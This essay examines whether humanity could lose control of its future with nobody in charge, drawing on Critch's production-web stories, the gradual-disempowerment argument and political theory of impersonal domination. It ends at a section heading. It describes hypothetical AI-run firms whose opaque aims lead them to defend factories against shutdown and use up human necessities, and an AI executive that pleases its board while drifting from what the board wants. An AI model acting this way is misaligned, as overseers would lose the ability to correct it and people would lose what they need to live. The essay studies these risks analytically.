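In Lo and Zhao's simulations, humanity flourished or headed for extinction depending on when a few AI systems happened to fail. Andrew Critch uses the term *robust agent-agnostic process* for the opposite case, in which the outcome depends little on accidents or on which people or machines are involved.

### A walk to a restaurant

Critch's example in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others carry on and she hurries to catch up. The walk is *robust* because it recovers from disturbances. It is *agent-agnostic* because it doesn't matter much who does what. The people in front choose the route and the rest follow, but those who start in front may end up at the back.

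A process can run the same way whoever takes part without being hard to stop, or the reverse. A line of people passing buckets of water to a fire works with anyone in any position, but it stops if one person walks off. A determined explorer may get past every storm on the way to the South Pole, but someone else in her place might have gone home.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who gave Critch input on the concept, calls a process agent-agnostic if roles such as producer and consumer explain the outcome better than the particular parties who fill them.

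Critch points out that if you want to keep one member of a group from walking to a restaurant, it is sometimes easier to change the whole group's mind than hers. The walkers can also change the plan themselves by agreeing to go home and cook. So people can still control an agent-agnostic process. Control of the walk is diffuse, and the walkers would lose it only if they had no way to agree on a different plan.

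Critch traces the robustness of these processes to a *control loop*, feedback that corrects any departure from a course. A thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold, and competition may make a similar correction by putting slow producers out of business. Somebody can adjust a thermostat, but there may be no way for anyone to adjust competition, so a control loop can exist without anyone in control. Critch warns against treating such a process as an agent. Whether it could still be said to rule is a separate question.

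He also thinks some of these processes are good for society. He supports Clark and Hadfield's proposal to have different ways of regulating AI compete in something like a market, so that regulation keeps up with the technology whichever one wins.

### The production web

Critch's main example is a story in which several companies sell an AI assistant for managers. The assistant becomes so good that managers let it run their staff directly. Firms that don't rely on it fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts it. The most automated firms begin to trade mainly with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Critch calls this network the *production web*. One firm in the network develops a version of the assistant that can do engineering, including improving the assistant itself. Within a few years, almost all the workers at these firms have left with generous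 retirement packages.

People enjoy plentiful cheap goods. But the companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the records they relied on. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them happy. The companies are hard to take to court, because competition cases depend on showing that consumers are worse off, and prices keep falling. By the time people realise that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, the factories are too well defended to shut down, and people depend on them too much. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

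Critch then tells the story again with different details.

| Version | What AI takes over first | What banks and governments do |
|---|---|---|
| Management first | Managers' work | Banks are too slow and regulators lose track |
| Engineering first | Programmers' work | The same |
| Banks adapt | Managers' work | Some banks automate, and regulators demand detailed reports |
| Fast | Deal-making, by programs that run their own businesses | Governments hesitate because people are getting free houses and food |

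In the third version, the regulators do their job better, but countries with looser rules attract the automated firms and boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. The fast version takes a year or two. In all four versions, competition favours whoever automates most, human institutions fall behind, and humanity dies out.

The versions have the same ending because Critch wrote them that way, changing who acts and in what order but keeping the pressure to produce as strong as before. They illustrate his idea, but they aren't evidence that a real economy would behave like this. One reader calls the post one of the most important ever written on AI risk, but doubts that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Big firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to automation. If a bank can stay slow for thirty years without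 losing its customers, then who runs it matters a good deal.

Critch tells a similar pair of stories about war. Two countries each build a system to detect attacks. In one story the systems retaliate automatically, and in the other officials have public instructions to retaliate when their system reports an attack. In both stories a system malfunctions and everyone dies. More reliable sensors would help, but Critch also blames the practice of deterring one enormous threat with another.

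His second war story depends on the officials doing as they were told. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly decided that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. A different officer might have reported it as a real attack. So even when a role has strict instructions, the person in it can sometimes change the outcome.

### Two explanations of one catastrophe

Critch offers two explanations for how humanity would die out if one of the production web stories came true. The agent-focused explanation is that many agents together would destroy humanity, each playing a significant part but none being mainly responsible. The agent-agnostic explanation is that competitive pressure to produce more would cause people to lose control and eventually die out. He thinks the two are compatible, just as chemistry and biology can both describe the human body.

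Someone who focuses on the agents would try to give each one a strong preference for keeping people alive and in charge, while someone who focuses on the process would try to reduce competitive pressure and find ways for companies to cooperate. Critch thinks both remedies are valuable and arguably necessary, though he says people still need to work out how much pressure is tolerable.

A company can start on the first remedy by itself. But if the pressure stays the same, a company with excellent intentions may lose its business to one without them, so the remedy has to reach nearly every company. Reducing the pressure would protect the well-meaning companies too, but no company can do that alone.

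It isn't obvious how to reduce it, either. Gilbert expects the danger to come from market failure and suggests that governments may need new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms. The existing grounds wouldn't help much in the production web, because consumers there keep getting a better deal. But breaking up large firms can make competition fiercer, and Critch mentions antitrust law as a reason companies might fail to agree to slow down. People who accept the agent-agnostic explanation could still disagree about whether the law should make firms compete or let them work together.

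Neither explanation tells us whether the companies could have made an agreement to prevent the disaster and kept it.

### If every firm served its owners

In the comments on Critch's post, the AI researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano argue that his story describes a familiar problem. An AI system is *aligned* when it does what the people it works for want, and Kosoy says the management assistants in the story aren't aligned with their users. If she is right, ordinary *misalignment* explains why humanity dies in the story, and no third category is needed.

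Christiano asks how the owners come to lose their resources. If every firm's AI served its shareholders, each firm would still automate, trade with the other automated firms and produce as much as they did. Competition might force it to invest heavily, but that doesn't determine how people eventually use the proceeds. If food or oxygen ran short, an aligned AI would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. He also wonders why the AI running a company wouldn't explain to its board where things were heading and ask for help in stopping it.

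In Critch's story, the companies appear to maximise production, but their true objectives are opaque networks of parameters that training shaped to produce good business results. As Christiano says, that sounds like a description of misaligned firms.

Another commenter gives a partial answer to Christiano by pointing out that a company can raise its share price and still harm its shareholders. It might poison the town where they live, or ruin a rival in which they also own shares, so that they lose more on the rival than they gain on the company. An AI that pursued the share price would be doing what companies usually ask of their managers, but Christiano could fairly call it misaligned, because an AI that cared about the shareholders' lives as a whole would avoid both harms.

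### Boards that stop checking

In his reply, Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree. He imagines an AI chief executive that meets its board regularly to make sure it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down and its rivals are getting ahead, so the board tells the AI to check with them less often. The AI warns that its decisions will then match their wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would like all the others to stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement.

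The boards are in the same position as the two developers in the prisoner's dilemma. Critch also warns that a small fault can grow when a system acts many times. If you multiply 0.9999 by itself a million times, you get almost zero. That is a reason not to treat nearly perfect alignment as perfect, although mistakes in real companies don't always compound, because some cancel out and others get noticed and corrected.

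Christiano objects that an AI that keeps its board happy from day to day, while moving further from what they really want, is a standard example of what alignment researchers are trying to prevent. Another participant suggests that the disagreement may depend on how much work the checks take. If a small team can do them in a couple of days, the AI starts out only slightly misaligned, and the board gives up control for a little speed. If the checks take a large fraction of the effort that went into training the AI, the board has a system it can barely supervise, and Christiano's description fits better.

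Kosoy adds that aligned AI systems could help to design the cooperation that Critch wants. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, thinks governments would also step in. A few states have most of the world's wealth and military power, and they already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Honest AI advisers would warn their leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else. There are few enough of these states that they could bargain with one another, and they have the power to make companies obey. Shulman accepts that this could change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers.

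Critch was less confident that states would hold back. He personally put the chance that two or more cultures would race each other into extinction this century at at least 10 per cent, and the chance of a world takeover by a single power at no more than about 3 per cent. He said both estimates had fallen a lot over roughly the previous three years.

He also tried to explain why people who care about human values might lose to people who don't. Suppose two countries want to preserve those values, but a business culture that cares only about power develops in one of them and makes it more productive. The other country lets a similar culture grow to keep up. The two business cultures then cooperate better than the countries do, and eventually take over both countries.

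Christiano asked for a concrete example. He didn't see why American manufacturers would share their methods freely with Chinese ones, since American firms that charged for theirs would do better. Critch suggested that highly automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less. Such an agreement could make the monopolies richer, but it doesn't explain why their owners would lose out. Christiano also thought that looking after people would cost so little that firms that did so would hardly fall behind.

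Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for a newsletter, suggested that the story would no longer seem very plausible if people made significant progress on either alignment or coordination. Critch agreed, so he wasn't claiming that perfectly loyal AI systems would destroy their owners. His dispute with Christiano was largely about which of the two problems more researchers should work on.

Kosoy and Christiano are right about the story as Critch wrote it. If AI systems served people well enough to warn them and help them bargain, it is hard to see how everyone would end up without food or oxygen. But Critch's reply shows that competition can cause misalignment. The boards in his story know what they are giving up. Calling the result misalignment describes the AI systems but leaves open whether the boards could have refused.

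The production web is a poor example of a world that nobody controls, because by the end AI systems with their own aims may be in control, if they can agree to change course. This objection doesn't apply to the spread of farming, which involved no AI.

### Institutions that need people

The production web is a story about companies, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture at the same time. According to the paper, this could happen without a sudden advance in AI and without AI systems conspiring to take power, and aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

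They give two reasons why these institutions serve people as well as they do. One is that people deliberately influence them, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is that the institutions can't work without people, which is easy to overlook because no one has ever seen an economy or a state that didn't need them.

Farmers, drivers and baristas supply a cup of coffee because they want to earn a living, and the customer can pay for it because somebody needs her work too. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI did the work instead, most people would lose their main source of income, and companies would have less reason to make what those people want.

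People would also find it harder to influence institutions deliberately. Strikers have little bargaining power if their employer can replace them with software. Earlier machines didn't have this effect on work as a whole, because they took over particular tasks and left people with others. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody has to decide what to calculate, whereas AI may eventually do both.

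Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states and economies have often treated people terribly. But even the worst governments needed people to do the work, which gave those people some influence. Such systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs. A government that could replace its people with AI would no longer face that limit.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than they are today, but they make a shrinking share of economic decisions. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet their basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

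Christiano's question about the owners applies here too. If wages disappeared and profits went to shareholders, the shareholders could still decide what the economy produced, so a small group of people would be in control. For nobody to be in control, the owners would have to lose their influence as well. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen because AI labour would be too fast and complex for people to oversee closely, and some AI systems might effectively own themselves. Their argument is much stronger for workers than for owners, because we know how much people depend on wages but have no experience of an economy that its owners can't oversee.

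### States that live on AI

A government that gets most of its money by taxing AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens than one that taxes their wages. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that competition helped create democracy in the first place, because countries that educated their people and gave them political power built stronger economies and armies. If AI could do the work and the fighting, the same competition might favour countries that spent less on their people.

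*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI through the tokens it uses, compares such governments to *rentier states*, which live on income from a resource such as oil. It claims that most citizens of its example countries, Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent a lot of oil money on jobs and subsidies for citizens. Those two countries are closer to relative disempowerment, since people there can live comfortably without much say in how the country is run.

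Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. That fits the paper's argument that governments should introduce the tax early, while they still have reasons to look after their citizens. But a tax on AI could make a government more dependent on AI for income, which is the condition Kulveit and colleagues warn about. Whether the tax helped would depend on citizens still having enough power to decide how the government spent the money.

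### Where the loss of influence might begin

*Who's in Charge* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with other people who use AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. Suppose the staff of a newspaper publish whatever their assistant drafts, and so produce far more articles than reporters who write their own. The newspaper could win most of the readers even if its articles no longer reflected what its staff cared about. Employment figures would not change, because people would still hold every job. This would happen only if teams with AI assistants were more productive and drifted away from the values of the people in them. Reporters who write their own articles could win instead if readers preferred articles that someone had thought about.

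In *Memetic Capture* (2026), by contrast, the process begins with culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. If AI distorts those values, people may vote for worse rules, which would let companies adopt AI faster and distort the culture further. The paper claims that social media algorithms have already changed election results and weakened trust in institutions, but its only source for this is a work from 2014, which predates most of the effects of social media. Algorithms plausibly influence what people believe, but that doesn't show that the rest of the cycle follows.

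Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on where the process begins, because they expect trouble in one institution to make the others worse. For example, a country might want to restrict AI to protect jobs, but companies that profit from AI could spend money on lobbying and advertising against the restrictions. If they won weaker rules, they would have more money for the next campaign.

### Whether people would fight back

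The most detailed published criticism of the argument is *Why do we need social singularity*, by the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026). Jedlička objects that the feedback in *Gradual Disempowerment* always makes matters worse. In its account, companies gain power, which helps them gain more, and nothing pushes in the opposite direction. He thinks this treats technology as if it developed by itself while society slid towards disaster without serious opposition, when in reality people losing their jobs or influence would organise to resist, and others would organise against them.

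Dafoe borrows the image of technology as an open door from the historian Alex Roland. Roland says that people decide whether to go through it, and Dafoe replies that competition forces them through. His reply also applies to processes that run the same way whoever takes part.

Kulveit and colleagues say little about forces that could reverse the trend, as Jedlička rightly says, but they do ask whether people would notice what was happening and stop it. They think people might not manage it, partly because AI could give states much more influence over what their citizens think and do. History is also less reassuring than Jedlička suggests, since workers and citizens have often won concessions because employers and governments needed them. If the argument is correct, opposition would be most effective before AI had replaced many people, but fewer people would have a reason to be angry then.

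Opposition gives people control only if it can change the direction of events. A country might have years of strikes, bans and counter-campaigns and still end up with something that neither side wanted.

Jedlička's more original point is that people react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. He argues that the expectation of extremely capable AI could similarly cause a sudden upheaval, which he calls a *social singularity*, before any such AI existed. Fear of losing control might lead people to restrict AI while they still could.

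Expectations can also speed up the process. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people and companies have less reason to invest in skills that they think AI will soon replace. A student who expects AI to take over translation may decide not to learn Japanese, and a publisher who would have hired her in a few years will have to use the software.

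## Whether a structure without a will can be said to rule

A student gives up learning Japanese because she expects translators to earn very little, although nobody forbids her to learn it. If thousands of others do the same, the profession shrinks without anyone having ordered it to. One could say that nothing rules these students, or that the market does. So the claim that nobody is in control may mean that nothing is, or that a structure with no wishes of its own is, such as a market or a bureaucracy. Political theorists have mostly argued about this as a question of freedom.

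### Compulsion with no one behind it

In *The Constitution of Liberty*, the economist Friedrich Hayek defines freedom as not being subject to coercion by the arbitrary will of others. One person coerces another by controlling her circumstances so that, to avoid something worse, she has to serve his ends instead of her own. This requires a threat of harm and an intention to make her act in a certain way. Hayek points out that English speakers say circumstances "compel" us but reserve "coerce" for what people do.

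For Hayek, a rock climber who sees only one way off a cliff is free, although he has hardly any choice. If he falls into a crevasse and can't get out, we call him unfree only as a figure of speech. Hayek thinks the same of someone who takes a distasteful job at a very low wage because her family would otherwise starve. As long as nobody put her in that position to make her do something, her predicament affects her freedom no more than a fire or a flood would. He also thinks a courtier who lives in luxury but must come whenever his prince calls may be less free than a poor peasant.

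Hayek's argument depends on treating freedom only as a relation between people. He insists on this because he fears that once people take freedom to mean the power to get what they want, a government can take away their liberty while promising them collective power over their circumstances. The ability to choose the world's long-run direction would count as power in this sense. On Hayek's account, each member of a population that lacks this ability may still be free.

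Hayek does allow that a seller can sometimes coerce a buyer. He gives as a clear case an oasis where people settled expecting to buy water at a reasonable price. One of its two springs dries up, and they then have to do whatever the owner of the other spring demands. *Hayek's Conception of Freedom* points out that ordinary trade would count as coercion too unless he adds that the service must be crucial to the buyer's existence or to preserving what she most values.

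Critics have attacked this exception. In *Hamowy's Critique of Hayek's Concept of Freedom*, Ronald Hamowy imagines a guest who cares intensely about social prestige, and a host who will invite him only if he washes all the silver and china. The bargain looks voluntary, but it is coercion by Hayek's definition. Another objection, from a Mises Institute article, is that Hayek shouldn't have counted the oasis owner as coercive, since Hayek accepts that a famous artist who refuses to paint for less than a very high fee coerces nobody.

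Suppose the oasis had fifty springs with fifty owners, and a drought drove the price of a barrel of water up to a month's wages. A settler might pay as much as she would have paid a monopolist, and be just as thirsty if she refused, yet Hayek would say that nobody had coerced her. His answer has some merit, because the monopolist can make her marry his son, whereas if one of fifty owners tried that, she would walk to the next spring. Competition protects her from the whims of any one owner, but not from the high price.

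In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, even if it never does. A slave with a kind master still has to keep him in a good mood. But for Pettit the dominating party must be an agent, which may be a person, a company or a group that acts as one. When jobs are scarce, a worker can be at the mercy of her foreman, and the foreman then dominates her, but the market doesn't. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit distinguishes hindrances that impose someone else's will on a choice from those that only make the choice harder to carry out, such as illness or bad luck.

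### Offices where nobody has to answer

Since the Greeks, political thinkers have classified governments by whether one person, a few, the best or the many rule. In *On Violence*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) adds bureaucracy, which she calls "rule by Nobody". She describes it as an intricate system of offices in which no one can be held responsible. Traditionally, a tyranny is a government that doesn't have to account for what it does. Arendt reasons that, by that definition, bureaucracy is the most tyrannical government of all, because no one is left who could even be asked to answer for what is done.

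If a woman loses her housing benefit because of a missing form, the clerk may agree that this is absurd but have no discretion. His supervisor has to follow the manual, and the officials who wrote it may have retired. In an essay in The New York Review of Books, Arendt describes a fully developed bureaucracy as "a tyranny without a tyrant", because everyone is equally powerless and there is nobody to argue with or put pressure on.

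Arendt's example of bureaucracy shows that people can suffer under a government that answers to no one, but such a government can still have someone in charge. If a minister could quickly rewrite the manual the clerks follow, then somebody has control and is either neglecting to use it or letting the clerks take the blame. The example would better support the conclusion that nobody rules if the minister's reforms had to pass through the same offices, and those offices always turned them into another form to fill in.

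Hayek, by contrast, thinks impersonal rules protect people. If the state punishes people only for breaking general rules it has announced beforehand, a citizen can plan her life around those rules and need not fear an official's dislike. The woman in the benefits office might welcome such rules if they let her know in advance which form she needed. But if the rule is senseless and she can't get anyone to reconsider it, she has a complaint that Hayek's argument doesn't answer.

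In *The Human Condition*, Arendt argues that rule by nobody also exists outside government offices. The head of an ancient household ruled it in the name of a single family interest. Modern societies, she argues, came to think of themselves as one enormous family, with one interest in economics and one acceptable opinion in polite company. Once enough people accept the shared interest or opinion, nobody has to enforce it in person, but this nobody "does not cease to rule for having lost its personality". Hayek says that a hostess who invites only people who dress and behave in a certain way isn't coercing them. Both may be right, since a guest can be free to stay at home and still live in a town where every hostess has the same rules.

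For Arendt, the absence of a ruler can be good. She says that to the Greeks, being free meant neither ruling nor being ruled, and that a citizen enjoyed this freedom among his equals, who were a minority of the people in a city. Both the citizens in the assembly and the applicants in the waiting room lack a master, but only the citizens can decide together to do something new. Arendt reserves the word "power" for this ability to act in concert, which belongs to a group and disappears when the group breaks up.

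Arendt also wants to reserve the word "force" for the forces of nature and of circumstances, including the energy that social movements release. By that standard, competition looks more like a force than a form of rule. A bureaucracy gives orders, and Arendt argues that any government falls when enough people stop obeying, but competition gives no orders to disobey. A baker who ignores it loses his customers, while the other bakers carry on.

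### Being at the mercy of the market

Karl Marx and some of his recent readers argue that a market can dominate people even though it gives no orders. Marx recounts in *Capital* that twenty-six pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood's, petitioned in 1863 for a law on the employment of children. The firms said they deplored the conditions but couldn't end them by agreement. Marx concludes that employers' treatment of workers doesn't depend on whether the employers are good or bad people, because competition forces the same conduct on all of them.

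In *Marx's Inferno* (2017), the political theorist William Clare Roberts argues that Marx shared the old republican fear of living at someone else's mercy and applied it to markets. A weaver's income depends on what strangers decide to buy and what other weavers decide to charge. None of them has to answer to her, and they are all in the same position. Roberts's argument depends on the premise that many separate choices can put a person at others' mercy much as a single master can.

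Pettit's definition suggests the best reply. The weaver's customers and rivals do not form an agent. None of them could spare her alone, and they have no means of deciding together to do so, so nobody has the kind of power over her that a master has over a slave. This might not console the weaver much, since a slave can at least plead with his master and she has nobody to plead with. Arendt makes the same complaint about bureaucracy.

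Søren Mau's *Mute Compulsion* (2023) takes its title from Marx's phrase for the pressure that economic relations exert without open violence. Mau argues that where some people own the land and machines that everyone needs to live, the rest have to work for them, and competition compels the owners to pursue profit. He concludes that power can lie in the way a society organises access to necessities, and need not always be something that one person has over another. Private ownership does depend on courts and police, who are agents, so someone who believes that only agents have power can object that the power is really theirs. But the police who keep strangers out of a factory don't decide what it has to pay to stay in business.

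Arendt thought Marx himself had left too little room for action. As she reads him, only one interest rules in his "socialized mankind", and it belongs to classes or to the species, but to "neither man nor men". People then submit to the process of life as they would to a natural force. This is close to saying that nothing rules them, and it makes it hard to see why anyone should try to change the process.

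The potters did try. Parliament extended the Factory Acts to their industry in 1864. The firms had truthfully said they couldn't stop by themselves, but Parliament could change the terms on which they competed. Their case supports Marx's claim that competition can compel employers, but it isn't an example of a process beyond everyone's control.

### A tenant whom nobody has wronged

In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the political theorist Iris Marion Young tells the story of Sandy, a single mother of two who has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. The flats she can afford are a long way from her job, so she spends her savings on a car. She then finds a flat but can no longer afford the deposit of three months' rent, and she and her children may become homeless. The people she deals with are mostly decent to her, and they follow the normal rules.

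Young calls this *structural injustice*. Many people act within accepted rules, and together they expose a whole group to deprivation or domination while giving others more opportunities. Young thinks Sandy's situation comes from social arrangements that people could change, so it would be wrong to call it bad luck. She concludes that those who take part in the arrangements share responsibility for changing them, even if none of them is to blame.

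This gives Young an answer to Hayek's comparison with a flood, since a city can build cheaper housing or limit deposits but can't control the weather. But if tenants, landlords, voters and governments couldn't change the housing market even together, Sandy's position would be much more like a flood victim's. Young's argument therefore works best where people have control and aren't using it. If nobody has control, the most she can ask is that people try to create a way of acting together.

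### Keeping a quantity on course

People also say that a market rules because it seems to correct itself. If bread is scarce, its price rises, more people bake it, and the price falls again. Engineers would call this control. *Regulation* is a better word here because it requires only something that responds to a deviation and something that reduces it, and neither has to prefer one price to another.

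In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch writes that competitive pressure doesn't "care" whether managers or engineers lose their jobs to machines first, putting the word in inverted commas. He warns against treating an agent-agnostic process as an agent, but sketches how one might. The process would be made up of other agents and would tend to keep working when somebody interfered with one of them.

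Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control* (2019), separates two things that AI researchers had been calling optimization. He uses "control" in the engineer's sense. His typical controller is a heat-seeking missile, which gets only one flight and has to correct its course as it goes. A selection process can try many options, evaluate each one and keep the best. Natural selection works this way, and so does a computer that tests one combination of settings after another. The two can also occur together, as when a chess program examines many moves and then has to play one.

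Demski arranges his controllers by how much they resemble an agent. A bottle cap works well but senses nothing, while a thermostat senses a difference and corrects it. He thinks of a plant as a very complicated thermostat with no target written down anywhere inside it. He suspects that systems start to seem like agents somewhere between a thermostat and a chess program, but admits he has no precise definition. He also suggests that only the final result matters in selection, while every step matters in control. He notes that evolution doesn't fit this distinction well, because it is clearly a selection process but has no final result.

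Competition among firms combines planning with selection. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes bankruptcy as a slow outer process that constrains faster and possibly mistaken planning inside the firm. A bakery manager forecasts next week's sales and adjusts her orders. Bankruptcy removes bakeries that lose money for too long, and involves no forecast. The manager has preferences about the future of baking, but a process without preferences determines which kinds of bakery survive.

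### Whether anyone can change the target

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defines an *optimizing system* without requiring it to have a mind. It is a system that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of end states, and keeps doing so when disturbed. A ball in a valley is an example, because it rolls to the bottom even if you push it partway up the side. Rolling billiard balls are not an optimizing system, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest.

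One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess, *x*, and adjusts it to reduce (*x*² − 2)², which is zero when *x* is right. At each step it calculates the slope, 4*x*(*x*² − 2), and subtracts a thousandth of it from the guess. A guess of 1 has a slope of −4, so the next guess is 1.004. If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, the slope becomes 84 and the next guess is 2.916. Either way, the program ends up at about 1.414.

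Flint says this works for any number, but the program is less robust than that. If someone enters −1, it settles on −1.414. If someone enters 30, the next guess is about −78, and later guesses get further and further from the answer. This illustrates Flint's point that all such systems return to their course only from within certain limits.

When a robot carries a vase across a room, we can say that the robot does the work, but we can't single out the part of a tree that makes it grow. A tree grows towards its full size, and may grow again from the stump if you cut it down, but no part of it is in charge of the rest. Flint adds that most optimizing systems contain no central mind. If he is right, a process that keeps recovering from interference is not thereby shown to have somebody directing it.

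He also asks how easily one could give a system a different target. A tiny change to the robot's memory would make it carry the vase somewhere else, but no tiny change will make a ball roll to a different place, and changing the shape of a tree's leaves would mean altering the genes in all its cells at once. Flint calls this property *retargetability*. It is the closest thing in his essay to political control, since a party in control can change the direction when its preferences change. If a thermostat in a locked office regulates the temperature for everyone in the building, the person with the key has control because they can change the setting.

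But retargetability isn't quite the same as control. Flint's test concerns very small changes, but people can also make large ones, such as digging a new valley with bulldozers. Hayek compares a lawmaker to someone who grows a crystal. The grower can't place each molecule, but he can create the conditions in which a crystal will form. If he can also choose conditions that produce the kind of crystal he wants, he controls the result.

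Someone can be able to wreck a process without being able to control it. A general might be able to start a war destructive enough to end all economic competition, but that ability wouldn't help him if he wanted a prosperous world with gentler competition.

### Free people in a future nobody controls

Arendt, Roberts and Mau can say that a structure such as a market rules people without claiming that it has control, since a market has no preferred future and can't change its mind. The three disagree with Hayek and Pettit, who think that only a person, or a group that acts as one, can make someone unfree. But both sides could accept that nobody is in control in a future shaped by selection.

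Hayek and Arendt would judge such a future differently. Bostrom's uploads hire out more and more of their own thinking to keep up with their rivals. They act under great pressure, but nobody has to threaten them. Hayek would have to call them free as long as no one uses the pressure to make them serve his own ends. He could still think their future terrible, because he says that "we may be free and yet miserable." For Arendt, the uploads would be unfree if they could no longer act together to do anything else, even though each could turn down any particular bargain.

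The disagreement also affects which remedies people might accept. If only agents can take away freedom, then the competition did not threaten the uploads' freedom, and a world government strong enough to end it would be a new danger. If a structure can also make people unfree, the uploads might be freer under that government than before, provided they could still hold it to account.

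## How to tell diffuse control from control by nobody

A group can share control so widely that no member seems to have any. In a national election, a single vote almost never decides who wins, yet the voters choose the government. A single diner in a loud restaurant can't change the noise level either, but the diners may be unable to change it even as a group. Knowing how little each person can do is therefore not enough to tell whether the group has control.

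### What diffuse control requires

Control over an outcome is diffuse when many parties each have some influence on it, none can settle it alone, and together they have a way to change it if enough of them want a different one. How many are enough depends on the procedure. A town vote may need a bare majority, while a new kind of cheese needs only enough buyers to cover the cost of making it.

An election is a clear case of diffuse control. Suppose 501 residents of a town want a park on an empty site and 500 want a car park. The town gets its park, but if one of the 501 changes her mind before the vote, it gets a car park. Votes are rarely that close, but the result still depends on what the voters want.

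Diffuse control requires more than influence. Pettit (2013), in *Democratic control*, argues that people control the state only if their influence pushes it in a direction they find acceptable. Another chapter of *On the People's Terms* contrasts such control with merely "wayward" influence. Passengers who wander about in a small boat affect its course, but they don't steer it. Pettit also wants citizens to have equal shares of control, because he is asking when a state is legitimate. Diffuse control doesn't require equality, since shareholders with very different holdings can control a company together.

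A consumer market is another plain case. If most customers come to prefer brown bread, bakers who sell it do better, and shops soon stock more of it. No customer decides this, and none has to think about what other customers want.

But customers have this control only over what they buy. Suppose everyone in a village would like the local bakery to survive, but each buys cheaper bread at the supermarket because her own few pounds won't save it. The bakery closes. As shoppers, they control what kind of bread is on sale but not who bakes it. So one has to specify the outcome before asking who controls it.

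### Four tests

The *wishes test* is whether the outcome would change if most of the parties wanted something else. It extends an idea of the political theorist Brian Barry's from one person to a group. Barry, whom *power and luck* (2012) discusses, takes power to be a person's ability to move an outcome from what it would otherwise have been towards what she wants. To tell whether she has power, we have to consider what would have happened if she had wanted something different.

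This test should change only the parties' wishes about the overall result and leave them the same reasons to look after themselves. It is easy to apply it too generously by removing those reasons as well. Two AI developers who stopped wanting to win would stop racing, but only because they no longer had a reason to race. In the prisoner's dilemma, both developers already prefer a world in which both are careful to one in which both race, and they race anyway.

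The *replacement test* is whether the outcome would change if different parties took the same positions. If new firms with the same customers and costs would behave like the old ones, their situation probably explains the behaviour. The test comes from Critch's idea of an agent-agnostic process, though he doesn't use it to decide who has control. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he compares his idea with what sociologists call a field, a part of social life where the surrounding structure explains people's behaviour better than freedom or chance does.

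The replacement test can mislead, because people sometimes want a process to work the same way whoever takes part. Critch admires organisations that do dangerous work reliably, and he credits their reliability to routines that don't depend on particular staff. A hospital may adopt a checklist because it works whichever nurse is on duty. Replacing the nurses would then change little, but the hospital would still be in control, since it could rewrite the checklist.

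Under the *bargaining test*, an outcome passes if the parties could have agreed to it beforehand. The test comes from Assadi, who counts a future as chosen if it lies within the dominant parties' bargaining range. But suppose two developers each get 1 if they both race or make no deal, and 3 if they are both careful. They would lose nothing by agreeing to race, but they would never choose that deal because both could do better by being careful. An outcome should therefore pass only if no other available outcome would suit all the parties better.

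The answer also depends on who takes part in the bargain. Critch quotes an essay from AI Impacts, a research group, in which a man and an AI system make a deal: "Bob has a great business, AI gets the future". The deal suits both of them but leaves the rest of the world worse off. It passes the test if only Bob and the AI count, but not if everyone does.

The *rules test* is whether the parties can change the rules together. It follows from the definition of control by nobody, which requires that no coordination open to the parties could redirect the process. The rules are whatever determines what each party gains or loses by its choices, including prices and penalties as well as laws.

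*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1973), shows how to work out how many parties would have to join in. It defines *k* as the smallest number who would be better off if they all showed restraint, even if nobody else did. For the thousand fish farms on the polluted lake, *k* is 301. If 301 farms run filters, pollution from the other 699 costs each of them $699 a month and the filter costs $300, leaving $1 of the original $1,000. If only 300 ran filters, those farms would earn nothing, as they do when everyone pollutes.

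Sometimes no number of people agreeing to hold back is large enough to change the outcome. Schelling points out that if an unlimited supply of drivers is waiting to use a motorway, those who agree to drive less won't reduce the congestion, because others will take their place. A group that wants to change the rules must be able to bind newcomers too.

### Ninety-nine cautious firms

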